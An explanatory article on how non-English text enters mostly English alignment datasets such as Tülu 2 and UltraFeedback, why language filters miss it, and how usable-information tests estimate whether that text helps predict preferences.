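# Non-English text in English instruction-tuning data, and where multilingual alignment gains come from

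## Alignment training and the question of where gains in other languages come from

Chat assistants begin as language models that can do little more than continue a text. Developers turn them into assistants by training them on sample requests with good answers, and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Most of this training data is in English, but the models tend to improve in other languages too. Researchers disagree about why.

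OpenAI reported an early case in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) says that the model "sometimes follows instructions in different languages", although such instructions were very rare in its training data. The paper's only example outside English is a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more story assignments of the same sort, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

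This is weak evidence. The team chose the prompt to illustrate the behaviour, though they did not select among the outputs, and the prompt asks for a story in French. They did not count how often the model succeeded, and they noticed that it often replied in English when the instruction was in another language.

The main text of the paper puts the English share of the data at over 96%. According to the appendix, the team ran language identification software on about 110,000 items, and it labelled around 96% of them English. They suspect the true share is 99% or higher, because the software makes mistakes. The rest covered at least 20 languages, including Spanish and Tibetan. About 4,400 items would be non-English if the English share is 96%, and about 1,100 if it is 99%. Some of the contractors who rated the model's answers also used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages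 they did not speak. So InstructGPT did get a little training outside English, which could partly explain its success in French.

Ouyang and colleagues leaned towards a different explanation, that the model had generalised the idea of following instructions. They valued this because paying people to supervise a model on every task would cost too much. If they were right, human supervision in English would also shape the model's behaviour in languages where nobody checks it.

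### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of general text. Pretraining may give the model a good command of German and a lot of information about France. But when prompted with the German for "Name two rivers in France", it may well produce another quiz question instead of an answer, because quiz questions often come in lists.

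Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which many researchers call instruction tuning, continues training the model on requests paired with good answers. One example might pair the instruction "Name two rivers in France" with the answer "The Loire and the Rhône". After enough such pairs, the model answers requests instead of continuing their text. InstructGPT's SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts.

Preference tuning comes next and trains the model on comparisons. The same instruction appears with two answers, such as "The Loire and the Rhône" and "France has many beautiful rivers", and a label marks the first as better. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and every pair in a ranking became one comparison.

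Developers can use the comparisons in two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. A common assumption ties its scores to human choices: for a request $x$, the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give one half. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its own answers earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning.

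Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate scorer. They showed that the best possible model under that penalised objective already determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the request. The term cancels when one compares two answers to the same request. In place of $r(x,y)$ one can therefore write

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

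which measures how much more probable the model in training, $\pi$, makes an answer than the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, does; $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Alignment training consists of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and the data for either stage can accidentally include text in other languages. In supervised fine-tuning, a German request with an answer gives the model direct practice in German. In preference tuning, the effect of a German comparison depends on the method. DPO trains the model directly on the comparison, while the older method uses it to train a reward model, which may then score only English answers.

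These datasets have grown a great deal since 2022. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses the recipe for Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and reports that it has 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. The model then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can verify. One per cent of the fine-tuning set would be 21,000 examples, more than InstructGPT's entire fine-tuning set. About 300,000 of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between the public and OpenAI's models. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the developers took the users' prompts and replaced older models' answers with answers from GPT-4.1. Members of the public write in whatever language they like, so the languages in such a mix depend heavily on how its makers filter it.

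### The counterfactual question

If a developer deleted every non-English example from the tuning data and trained again from the same base model, how much of the gain in other languages would remain?

Let $S_L(D)$ be a model's score in language $L$ after tuning on dataset $D$, and $S_L(\varnothing)$ the score of the base model before any tuning. With $D_{\mathrm{en}}$ for the English examples alone, the share of the gain that survives is

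$$\frac{S_L(D_{\mathrm{en}}) - S_L(\varnothing)}{S_L(D) - S_L(\varnothing)}$$

For a language that improved, a value near 1 means the non-English examples added almost nothing. A value near 0 means the gain depended on them, though it may have depended on the English examples too. The value can also exceed 1 if bad translations in the data were hurting the model's performance.

Deleting examples shrinks the dataset, however, and a smaller dataset may make a worse assistant in every language. An experimenter can replace the deleted examples with English ones, or keep a fixed English set and add other languages to it. *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) calls swapping one language for another "substitution" and adding languages "augmentation". It points out that substitution changes the amount of English as well as the mix of languages, so a change in the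 scores could come from either.

The gain could come from three places. One is the non-English examples themselves, which directly teach the model what a good answer in German or Korean looks like. Another is the English examples, through cross-lingual transfer, in which training in one language improves the model in another. On this account, a model that learns to answer questions by training on English examples has learned something that does not depend on English.

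The remaining possible source is pretraining. A base model that has read a great deal of German may already be able to answer in German, and tuning in any language may only bring out that ability. Some support comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 could perform tasks in other languages when prompted carefully but otherwise rarely followed instructions in them. The team also mixed general pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to keep the model from losing skills, and the version that wrote the frog story was trained this way.

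Deleting the non-English examples and repeating the tuning is a good way to separate their effect from that of the English examples. It cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because both runs start from the same base model. That would require changing the base model while keeping the tuning data fixed. The English examples and pretraining are also compatible explanations of the gain. Transfer into German requires a model that already has some ability in German, so pretraining could supply that ability and English tuning could make the model more likely to use it. If most of the gain remained after the deletion, that would fit this combination well.

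Two papers from 2024 disagree about why alignment training improves models in other languages. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) credits non-English text in a fine-tuning dataset. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) studies a preference dataset and calls the gain a positive externality, or unplanned benefit, of training on English. Neither paper compares a model's scores in other languages with and without the non-English text. Ryan and colleagues used models that others had already trained and released, and they acknowledge that they could not test the effect of changing one factor.

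### What counts as a gain

A report that a model got better in German can mean that its answers are more often correct, that it replies in German more often, or that German speakers prefer its replies. In the earlier example of a German request for two French rivers, the English reply "The Loire and the Rhône" is factually correct but in the wrong language for a user who expected German. Researchers call this an off-target reply. A reply in German that names the right rivers may still be rated below another by German speakers.

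Correct answers are the easiest of these to measure, and Ryan and colleagues measured them with two tests. In TyDiQA, the model has to pull the answer to a question out of a short passage. In Belebele, it reads a passage and picks from four options, and the researchers looked only at which of the letters A to D the model made most probable. A model can therefore improve on Belebele without writing a word of the language. Some of the gain might even come from getting used to the multiple-choice format, which English examples could teach.

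To follow instructions in the user's language, a model must also reply in that language, and it can get this wrong even when it understands the prompt. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a Slovene assistant that began to answer English prompts in Slovene after its developers tuned it on English conversations they had translated into Slovene. They corrected this by adding about 20,000 English examples to the 80,000 Slovene ones. The model presumably still knew English, but it had learned from the data to reply in Slovene. A model tuned only on English answers could similarly learn to reply in English to prompts in other languages.

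The last sense concerns whether the model meets people's preferences and follows safety rules equally well across languages. For example, a German answer should be as polite and helpful as an English one, and the model should refuse a dangerous request in Swahili if it would refuse it in English. Zhang and colleagues studied this sense, but their evidence is about how well a model predicts which of two answers a dataset marks as better, and their result may not hold for reading comprehension. The two 2024 papers disagree about what causes the gain, but they measured it differently, so each could be right about the gain it measured.

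### Whether to filter, keep or collect non-English data

Developers have to decide whether to filter out the non-English text they find. Filtering saves compute if the text contributes nothing, and Zhang and colleagues suggest removing some of it for this reason. But if a small amount helps a lot, removing it does damage that tests in English may never detect. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that 40 multilingual examples in an English tuning set were enough to substantially improve instruction-following in other languages. Even the small amount of non-English text in InstructGPT's data looks large by comparison.

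*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a paper on models that imitate users, reports that keeping only English conversations cut one version of WildChat from 2,110,103 conversations to 1,016,665. The same filter would remove a smaller share of some other datasets. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) reports 54,352 English conversations out of 76,920 records in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. For HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built from crowdworkers' comparisons, it reports 168,805 out of 169,352. Part of the drop in both datasets comes from checks on conversation structure rather than language.

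Some developers deliberately collect fine-tuning data in other languages. The data for Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, includes 1.4 million multilingual examples and another 944,000 in low-resource and regional languages, 46,000 of them in Romansh (*Apertus*, 2025). Recent experiments offer some support for this approach. In 220 fine-tuning runs on mathematics and on calls to software tools, Dhaliwal and colleagues found that training on English alone was usually not the best choice, and that adding a single other language tended to improve results even in English. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) started from 1,000 English problems and found that adding parallel versions in other languages raised average accuracy outside English from 51.74% to 55.82%. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning in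 eleven languages, found considerable transfer without training data in the target language, but Swahili and Telugu improved more with data in those languages.

All of these experiments used data that researchers had prepared for the purpose. The text at issue in the 2024 dispute got into the datasets by accident, and much of it may be badly translated. A developer could reasonably discard that text and still pay for good examples in the same languages.

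## How badly translated text gets into datasets meant to be English

Ryan and colleagues wanted to explain why Tülu 2 had improved in so many languages, so they counted the languages in its supervised fine-tuning data. Tülu 2 is a family of open assistants that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2023. Its data contained 1,146,844 English utterances (single messages from the user or the assistant), or 86.9% of the total. The other 13.1% were in 50 other languages. They also found that UltraChat, the fine-tuning data for another open assistant called Zephyr, was 99.9% English.

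| Language | Share of Tülu 2 | Share of UltraChat | Utterances in Tülu 2 | Utterances in UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.9% | 99.9% | 1,146,844 | 1,458,969 |
| Spanish | 2.5% | 0.06% | 33,091 | 876 |
| French | 2.3% | 0.025% | 30,977 | 359 |
| Korean | 1.8% | 0.0003% | 23,293 | 4 |
| Japanese | 1.6% | 0.0006% | 20,926 | 9 |
| German | 0.93% | 0.0045% | 12,270 | 65 |
| Portuguese | 0.71% | 0.0016% | 9,376 | 23 |
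| Russian | 0.69% | 0.0009% | 9,137 | 13 |
| Italian | 0.56% | 0.0023% | 7,342 | 33 |
| Indonesian | 0.29% | 0.0002% | 3,761 | 3 |

Except for English, the UltraChat shares here are 100 times the published ones, because the paper prints fractions in a percentage column. The paper has a similar error for Bengali in Tülu 2. It lists 71 utterances as 0.000058% of the data, but 71 out of about 1.32 million is roughly 0.005%. The data contains hardly any Bengali by either figure, so the corrections do not affect the paper's argument.

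Almost all the non-English text in Tülu 2 came from three sources. The shared ChatGPT conversations in ShareGPT supplied 141,970 utterances. Another 16,801 came from FLAN, a collection of academic datasets formatted as instructions, and 11,441 came from Open Assistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote.

These are counts of messages, not training examples. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the Tülu 2 mixture as 326,154 examples, so an average example has about four messages. ShareGPT makes up about a third of the examples, but its conversations tend to be long, so it makes up a larger share of the messages. Deleting every example with non-English text would therefore not necessarily remove 13.1% of the examples.

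### How reliable the count is

Ryan and colleagues ran two language identification programs on every utterance, one from Google and one from Facebook, and kept an utterance only if both gave it the same label. This is sensible because a single program makes many mistakes, and two programs will less often make the same one.

Discarding the utterances on which the two programs disagreed also removes much of the text that is hardest to classify, because programs are most likely to disagree about very short messages, code, and messages that mix two languages. Ryan and colleagues do not report how many utterances they discarded. The 13.1% is a share of the text on which both programs agreed, so the share of the whole dataset could be higher or lower.

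Chinese is surprisingly absent from the table. Indonesian is tenth with 3,761 utterances, so Chinese must have had fewer, although one would expect a lot of it in conversations from the public. This may be because Google's program labels simplified and traditional Chinese separately, while Facebook's uses one label for both. If Ryan and colleagues compared the labels literally, every Chinese utterance would have looked like a disagreement between the two programs. They do not explain how they matched the labels, so this is a guess. If it is right, the true non-English share of Tülu 2 is higher than they reported.

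They also suggest that UltraChat's makers filtered it more aggressively, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT generated both sides of the conversations, so no member of the public had a chance to write in Spanish. A dataset whose prompts come from an English-language process can be almost entirely English without any language filter.

### Shared chats, translation exercises and volunteers

ShareGPT collected whatever its users posted. The version used to train Vicuna, an early open assistant, was never public, so Ivison and colleagues took a reproduction with "unfiltered" in its name from the website Hugging Face. They split long conversations into blocks and used all 114,046 resulting examples, because ShareGPT had given strong results in earlier work.

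The Tülu 2 team applied one filter to the whole mixture, removing examples that mentioned other language models, such as GPT-4 or Claude, so that Tülu 2 would not misidentify itself. The sizes they list for the separate sources add up to 330,490, so this filter removed about 4,300 examples. It did not check what language an example was in, and their list of sources does not say which languages each one contains. They did consider other languages when evaluating their models, using TyDiQA as a measure of "multilinguality".

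Text from ShareGPT need not be badly translated. When a Korean user asks ChatGPT a question in Korean, the question is native Korean, and the answer may be good Korean too. But people also use chatbots to translate. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, describes a collection of 103,415 entries based on ShareGPT. The collection includes 6,206 conversations with GPT-4 on demanding tasks, such as translation, and another 58,674 informal conversations in several languages.

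Browser translation tools, which replace the text on a page with a translation, are another possible route. If someone who does not read English well uses ChatGPT through such a tool and then shares the page, the saved conversation may contain machine translation that neither the user nor ChatGPT wrote. These tools usually leave extra tags in the page's HTML, which a researcher could look for. However, the copy that Ivison and colleagues used had already gone through HTML cleaning, which would probably have removed the tags. Neither they nor Ryan and colleagues report looking for such traces, and it is unclear how much text entered this way.

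FLAN includes other languages by design. Its makers took existing academic datasets and put each item into a template worded as a request. For example, a dataset of paired English and Spanish sentences becomes a series of requests to translate each English sentence, with the Spanish one as the answer. *Nile-Chat* (2025), a paper on assistants for Egyptian Arabic, lists translation, question answering and summarisation among FLAN's tasks when it describes the Tülu mixtures.

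Ivison and colleagues took 100,000 examples from FLAN, half of them from its step-by-step reasoning subset. If each example consists of one request and one answer, the 16,801 non-English utterances are about 8% of the 200,000 total. If Ryan and colleagues left the reasoning subset out of their count, the share is about 17%. An exercise in translating English into Spanish usually counts as one English utterance and one Spanish one, so a dataset can contain many answers in other languages even if its users all write in English.

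Most of the non-English text in Open Assistant is probably native writing, because volunteers from many countries wrote and rated its conversations, often in their own languages. Several people could reply to the same message, so each conversation branches like a tree. Ivison and colleagues kept the branch with the highest quality ratings from each tree, for a total of 7,708 examples. A well-written Spanish conversation could be selected as easily as an English one. The 11,441 non-English utterances average about 1.5 per example, so other languages make up a large part of this source.

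Developers then combine these collections, and each new mixture inherits the languages of its parts. Open-Orca consists of FLAN tasks with longer explanations written by GPT models, and Tülu 2 includes 30,000 examples from it as well as the 100,000 from FLAN itself. Ryan and colleagues also studied OpenChat, an assistant trained on ShareGPT, Open-Orca and Open Assistant. Its developers did not release the full dataset, so the researchers could only infer from its overlap with Tülu 2 that it was multilingual. A developer who downloads such a mixture may never look at the original sources.

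### The making of UltraFeedback

Zhang and colleagues noticed poor translations in the preference dataset UltraFeedback, whose prompts come partly from the same sources. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) wanted a large and varied set of comparisons without the expense of human raters. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, generated answers with language models, and used GPT-4 to grade them.

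A later paper, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), lists the number of prompts from each source. FLAN supplied 20,939, ShareGPT 19,948, and UltraChat 9,929. Another 10,000 came from Evol-Instruct, a set of instructions that a language model had made more complex. Two small sets of trick questions, FalseQA and TruthfulQA, supplied 2,339 and 811. Almost two thirds of the prompts came from FLAN and ShareGPT, the two largest sources of non-English text in Tülu 2.

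The way Cui and colleagues sampled FLAN may have increased the amount of translation. They took 3,000 prompts from its reasoning subset and ten from each task in the other three subsets, so the remaining 18,000 or so FLAN prompts would cover about 1,800 tasks. A small task translating between two rarely used languages contributes as many prompts as a huge English one. This makes the dataset more varied, as Cui and colleagues intended, but probably also adds more languages in which the answering models were weak.

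Cui and colleagues excluded overly long FLAN prompts and checked for overlap with test questions, but they do not mention checking the language of prompts when they describe how they collected them. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues report what share of UltraFeedback is not in English.

Tülu 2 allows a rough estimate of how many UltraFeedback prompts are not in English. If nearly all of Tülu 2's examples outside ShareGPT consist of one request and one answer, ShareGPT accounts for about 870,000 of Tülu 2's utterances, and about one in six of those is not in English. At the same rate, ShareGPT would have contributed about 3,300 non-English prompts to UltraFeedback, or 5% of UltraFeedback's prompts. FLAN's translation exercises would add more.

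Zhang and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback in an experiment that offers another clue. They say they removed the half of the examples whose non-English words were least useful for predicting preferences, but the dataset only shrank from 61,000 examples to 52,000. "Half" must therefore refer to a group of about 18,000 examples, or about 30% of the dataset, presumably those in which their software found any non-English words. This group would include English examples that only contain a foreign name, or code that the software mistook for another language. The two estimates measure different things, and neither can replace a proper count.

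### Seventeen models of very uneven quality

Cui and colleagues drew the answers from a pool of 17 models. Three were commercial (GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard), ten belonged to the LLaMA family of open models, and the other four were MPT, Falcon, StarChat and Pythia. For each prompt they picked four models at random. They wanted a mixture of good and bad answers so that a reward model would not simply learn to recognise the style of the best models.

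GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The averages in Ivison and colleagues' 2024 paper are 4.50 for GPT-4 itself, 4.48 for ChatGPT, 2.97 for Alpaca, 2.60 for Pythia and, at the bottom, 2.57 for Falcon. These averages cover all prompts, most of which are in English. The gap may well be larger in Korean or Telugu, because the open models of 2023 were trained mainly on English text.

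If every model was equally likely to be picked, about 42% of the prompts received no answer from any of the three commercial models. For a Korean prompt in that group, the dataset's four answers are in Korean from models that may barely have known the language, in English, or in a mixture of the two. Cui and colleagues also placed a guiding principle before each prompt, such as an instruction to be truthful. The principles they wrote, and those GPT-4 wrote from their examples, were presumably in English, which could have made the models more likely to switch to English partway through an answer.

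The grading would not have removed such answers, because GPT-4 scored them on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, but not on fluency. Developers who train on UltraFeedback usually turn the scores into pairs, marking a high-scoring answer as better and a lower-scoring one as worse, so if all four answers are in bad Korean, one of them still becomes the preferred answer.

Developers also had little reason to replace the weak models. In the 2024 study, Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 three times, each time on 10,000 prompts with answers from only the strongest, the middle or the weakest models in the pool. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so the quality of the models made little difference. They concluded that GPT-4's choice between two answers mattered more than how good the answers were. But they acknowledge that they did not test multilingual performance,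 so poor answers in other languages could do harm that their tests would not detect.

### Why the text reads like poor translation

The evidence for bad translation in UltraFeedback is limited. Zhang and colleagues write that they noticed "when skimming through the dataset" that the multilingual examples are "often poorly translated from English", but they do not count the bad translations or say which languages they looked at. Ryan and colleagues report nothing about the quality of the non-English text in Tülu 2. The remark about UltraFeedback is not a good reason to think most of that text is badly translated too, especially as Open Assistant's volunteers often wrote in their own languages.

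The impression could still be correct because of how Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback. The dataset includes translation exercises from FLAN and records four different models' answers to each one. When a prompt asks for a Telugu translation of an English sentence and Pythia tries to answer, the result is a poor translation from English. The bad translation is then a model's wrong answer to an exercise rather than a sign that someone translated the dataset badly, and GPT-4 may have given it a low score.

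A model that is weak in a language can also produce text that looks translated, even when it is only answering a question. It may use English word order, translate idioms word for word, or use English words when it lacks the local ones. A reader who skims the data cannot easily distinguish this text from machine translation.

Some prompts may also have gone through a translation program before they reached the dataset. These programs cause particular trouble when an example depends on the specific words used. For example, an English prompt might ask for a word that rhymes with "cat", with the answer "hat". A literal German translation asks for a rhyme for "Katze" and gives the answer "Hut", which does not rhyme. Each word is translated correctly, but the example now teaches the model a false rhyme. Similar problems occur with names that are also ordinary words, and with code, which stops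 working if its commands are translated.

Other projects have translated UltraFeedback on purpose, and they show that the translation method affects where errors end up. *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024), a paper on a Dutch assistant, describes using GPT-4 to translate the first user message of each example into Dutch. Two language models then wrote new answers to the Dutch prompts. This method can introduce translation errors into the prompts, but the answers are only as unnatural as the models' own Dutch. *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (2024), by a Basque team, describes translating the prompts and both answers automatically, which produced 61,135 examples in which the preferred answer is also a machine translation.

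Both projects treated UltraFeedback as an English dataset. The Dutch paper calls it "the original English Ultra Feedback dataset", and the Basque team describes its work as translation from English to Basque. Automatic translation can ruin any prompts that are themselves translation exercises. For example, a request to translate an English sentence into Spanish no longer makes sense once that sentence has been machine-translated into Basque. Anyone who adds such a dataset to a larger mixture will also add these errors.

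### Why filters miss non-English text

None of the filters described so far checks what language the text is in. The Tülu 2 team removed mentions of other models, and Cui and colleagues removed long FLAN prompts and looked for overlap with tests. Developers who want only English text usually run a language identification program, but even a good one can cause problems when nearly all the text is English.

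Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 100,000 messages are not in English, and the program mislabels 1% of the English ones. It will flag about 990 English messages along with the 1,000 non-English ones, so about half of the text it flags is English, even though it is right 99% of the time. OpenAI's suspicion that software had undercounted the English in InstructGPT's data fits this pattern. A developer who sees many false alarms may make the program less sensitive, and more non-English text will then get through.

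Accuracy also varies widely between languages. *An Open Dataset and Model for Language Identification* (2023) reports scores of about 0.99 for English and about 0.04 for Dyula, a West African language. Such errors matter a lot when counting how much text a dataset contains in each language, and they make the lower end of any list of 51 languages unreliable. They matter less for a filter that only has to separate English from everything else. The filter still removes Dyula text if the program mistakes it for a related African language, but fails if the program mistakes it for English.

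Language-identification programs are most likely to miss non-English text when it is mixed with English. A Spanish question that includes a long English error message may be classified as English, and so may an English conversation with one answer in French. If a developer labels each conversation as a whole, the French answer stays in. Labelling each message separately would catch it, but very short messages are hard to classify. "Hotel in Berlin", for example, could be English or German. Code is also hard to classify because most programming languages use English keywords, whatever language the programmer speaks.

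A developer can also use a language model to do the sorting. Ivison and colleagues (2024) needed more prompts for reinforcement learning, so they gathered candidates from UltraFeedback, WildChat and LMSYS-1M and had the largest Tülu 2 model tag each one by topic. They dropped every prompt tagged "Multilingual" or "Unclear" because they wanted "clear queries made in English". They then examined a small portion of the remaining prompts by hand and found them to be of high quality.

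A language model can recognise a translation exercise that a simpler program would label as English. But the instructions for the tags were inconsistent. One line defined "Multilingual" as any query that involves another language, while a second line applied the tag to queries written in another language. An English request for a translation into French fits only the first definition. Ivison and colleagues do not report how many prompts the tag removed or how often the model applied it correctly.

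Ivison and colleagues also used this language filter only for the extra prompts. They trained their reward models on UltraFeedback pairs from a version that another group had cleaned by hand and stripped of TruthfulQA prompts. They removed malformed examples, such as conversations with empty turns, but they describe no language filter for the pairs. A reward model could therefore learn from comparisons in several languages and then score answers to new prompts that were almost all in English.

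Language filtering was still not standard practice a year later. He and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and from the informal part of their ShareGPT collection. The only initial filter they describe for either source is a length limit, which left 33,717 prompts from ShareGPT. They call the ShareGPT conversations multilingual but do not count the languages. Shared conversations can also have problems other than language. In one example prompt they print, a user asks for summaries of two marketing courses, and both times the assistant replies that it likes lemon juice in its cooking.

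The languages in some newer datasets, such as the one used for the Swiss model Apertus, are easier to identify because the developers chose them. Olmo 3's data is harder to judge. The newer answers its developers added to the WildChat prompts should contain fewer bad translations, but the prompts remain as the public wrote them, in whatever languages passed the filters.

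## A test of whether non-English words help predict preferences

A developer can test whether non-English text is useful by training a model on it alone, without counting it or judging the translations. Zhang and colleagues took pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, kept only the non-English words, and trained a language model to predict which answer the dataset marks as better. The model learned almost nothing. They took this as a sign that English data is responsible when alignment training improves a model in other languages. Their evidence is stronger than OpenAI's French frog story because they tested the non-English text directly.

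The test relies on usable information, which measures how much a text helps a particular kind of model to make a prediction.

### Information that a model can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces usable information with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Claude Shannon's information theory, these messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a real reader without the key learns nothing. Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a limited set of models, called a predictive family and written $\mathcal{V}$, which is why usable information is also called V-information.

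In a preference dataset, let $X$ be the text of a prompt with two answers, and let $Y$ be the label that marks one answer as better. The V-entropy of $Y$ is a measure of how hard the label is to predict without seeing the text:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[\varnothing](Y)$ is the probability that the model $f$ gives the correct label when its input is empty. The logarithm turns this probability into bits of surprise. A probability of 1 corresponds to 0 bits, one half to 1 bit, and one quarter to 2 bits. The formula averages the surprise over the data and takes the lowest average that any model in the family can reach.

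The same calculation for a model that does see the text gives the conditional V-entropy:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

The V-information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$, is the difference between the two, or how much surprise the text removes:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Xu and colleagues require that, for any prediction a model in the predictive family can make, the family also contain a model that makes that prediction whatever the input is. Seeing the text can therefore never make the best model worse, so V-information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, and the encrypted messages count as informative again.

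Searching a whole family of neural networks for the best model is impossible, so Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, describe a practical substitute. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the texts with their labels, and another on the same labels with empty texts. Then they compare the probabilities that the two copies assign to the labels of held-out examples.

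They also introduced pointwise V-information (PVI), which is the same comparison for a single example. If $g$ is the copy trained on empty texts and $g'$ the copy trained on real ones, the PVI of a text $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

Suppose $g$ gives each label a probability of 50%. If $g'$, which reads the two answers, gives the correct label a probability of 80%, its surprise is 0.32 bits instead of 1 bit, and the PVI is 0.68. If $g'$ gives the correct label a probability of only 30%, its surprise is 1.74 bits and the PVI is −0.74. The average PVI over the held-out examples is the estimate of the dataset's V-information.

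A negative PVI means that the model would have done better by ignoring the input (*Mecha-nudges for Machines*, 2026). This can happen because the label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined the eight examples with the lowest PVI in a set of harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and judged three mislabelled and three ambiguous. In one example, a user asks how to get a fake licence plate so that the police cannot find him. The dataset prefers an answer claiming that there are legal ways to get fake plates over one that asks whether he is hiding from the police. The PVI is −1.92, so if the model would have given the official label a probability of 50% without the text, it gave that label only about 13% with it.

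### Why the model family matters

The same text can contain a lot of usable information for one model and none for another. Ethayarajh and colleagues give encryption and translation into a language with a very complex grammar as two ways to make a text harder to use. Neither changes what an ideal reader could work out. But for a model that has never learned Telugu, a Telugu answer is much the same as an encrypted text without the key. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that the amount of usable information depends on the data, what the predicting model can express, and what kinds of patterns it tends to learn.

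A figure in bits therefore needs the name of a model next to it. Zhang and colleagues report "T5-usable information" because they mostly used T5-base, a small language model from Google. Their result for non-English words is about what T5-base could learn from those words.

Preparing the text differently can also change the amount of usable information. Decrypting a message adds no information in Shannon's theory, but makes the message much more useful to a reader. It can therefore make sense to extract one feature of a text, such as its length, and give it to the model separately.

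A researcher may also want to know how much a text adds to something the model already has. Hewitt and colleagues defined a conditional form of V-information for this in *Conditional probing* (2021). If $\Phi(X)$ is some feature of the text, the conditional V-information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y \mid \Phi(X)) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \Phi(X)) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \Phi(X), X)$$

Both models take the feature as input, and only one also takes the full text. Any difference between them therefore comes from information in the text that the feature doesn't contain.

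### What a fraction of a bit is worth

The numbers in this dispute are small, so it helps to put them in more familiar terms. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, a model given no text can only assign each label a probability of one half, so the entropy is 1 bit. A model that always picked the right answer with full confidence would extract the whole bit.

Now take a model that is right 59.2% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 59.2%. Such a model is calibrated, because its confidence matches its accuracy. It has a surprise of 0.76 bits when it is right and 1.29 bits when it is wrong, for an average of about 0.975. It has extracted about 0.025 bits. In general, a model of this kind that is right with probability $p$ extracts

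$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At 51% accuracy this comes to about 0.0003 bits. The information falls much faster than the accuracy does: an advantage over guessing that is nine times smaller is worth about 80 times fewer bits.

The conversion works only for a model that is equally confident about every pair. A model that predicted 2.5% of the pairs correctly with full confidence and the rest at chance would also extract 0.025 bits, but its accuracy would be only about 51%.

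### Ten tests for a dataset

Zhang and colleagues wanted tests for datasets that work like programmers' unit tests, which are small automatic checks that software behaves as it should. They define ten tests based on five quantities. For each quantity, one test passes if the estimate is above a small threshold, and the opposite test passes if it is below. They set the threshold at 0.01 bits because an estimate from a finite dataset can differ slightly from zero even when the true value is zero.

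The table lists the tests for the case where the feature $\Phi$ is the English words in a text. The complement $\Phi'$ is everything else, here the non-English words.

| Quantity | What it measures in this case | Test that passes above 0.01 | Test that passes below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(X \to Y)$ | What the full text contributes | Viability | Unviability |
| $I(\Phi \to Y)$ | What the English words contribute alone | Applicability | Inapplicability |
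| $I(\Phi' \to Y)$ | What the non-English words contribute alone | Non-exclusivity | Exclusivity |
| $I(X \to Y \mid \Phi)$ | What the full text adds to the English words | Insufficiency | Sufficiency |
| $I(X \to Y \mid \Phi')$ | What the full text adds to the non-English words | Necessity | Redundancy |

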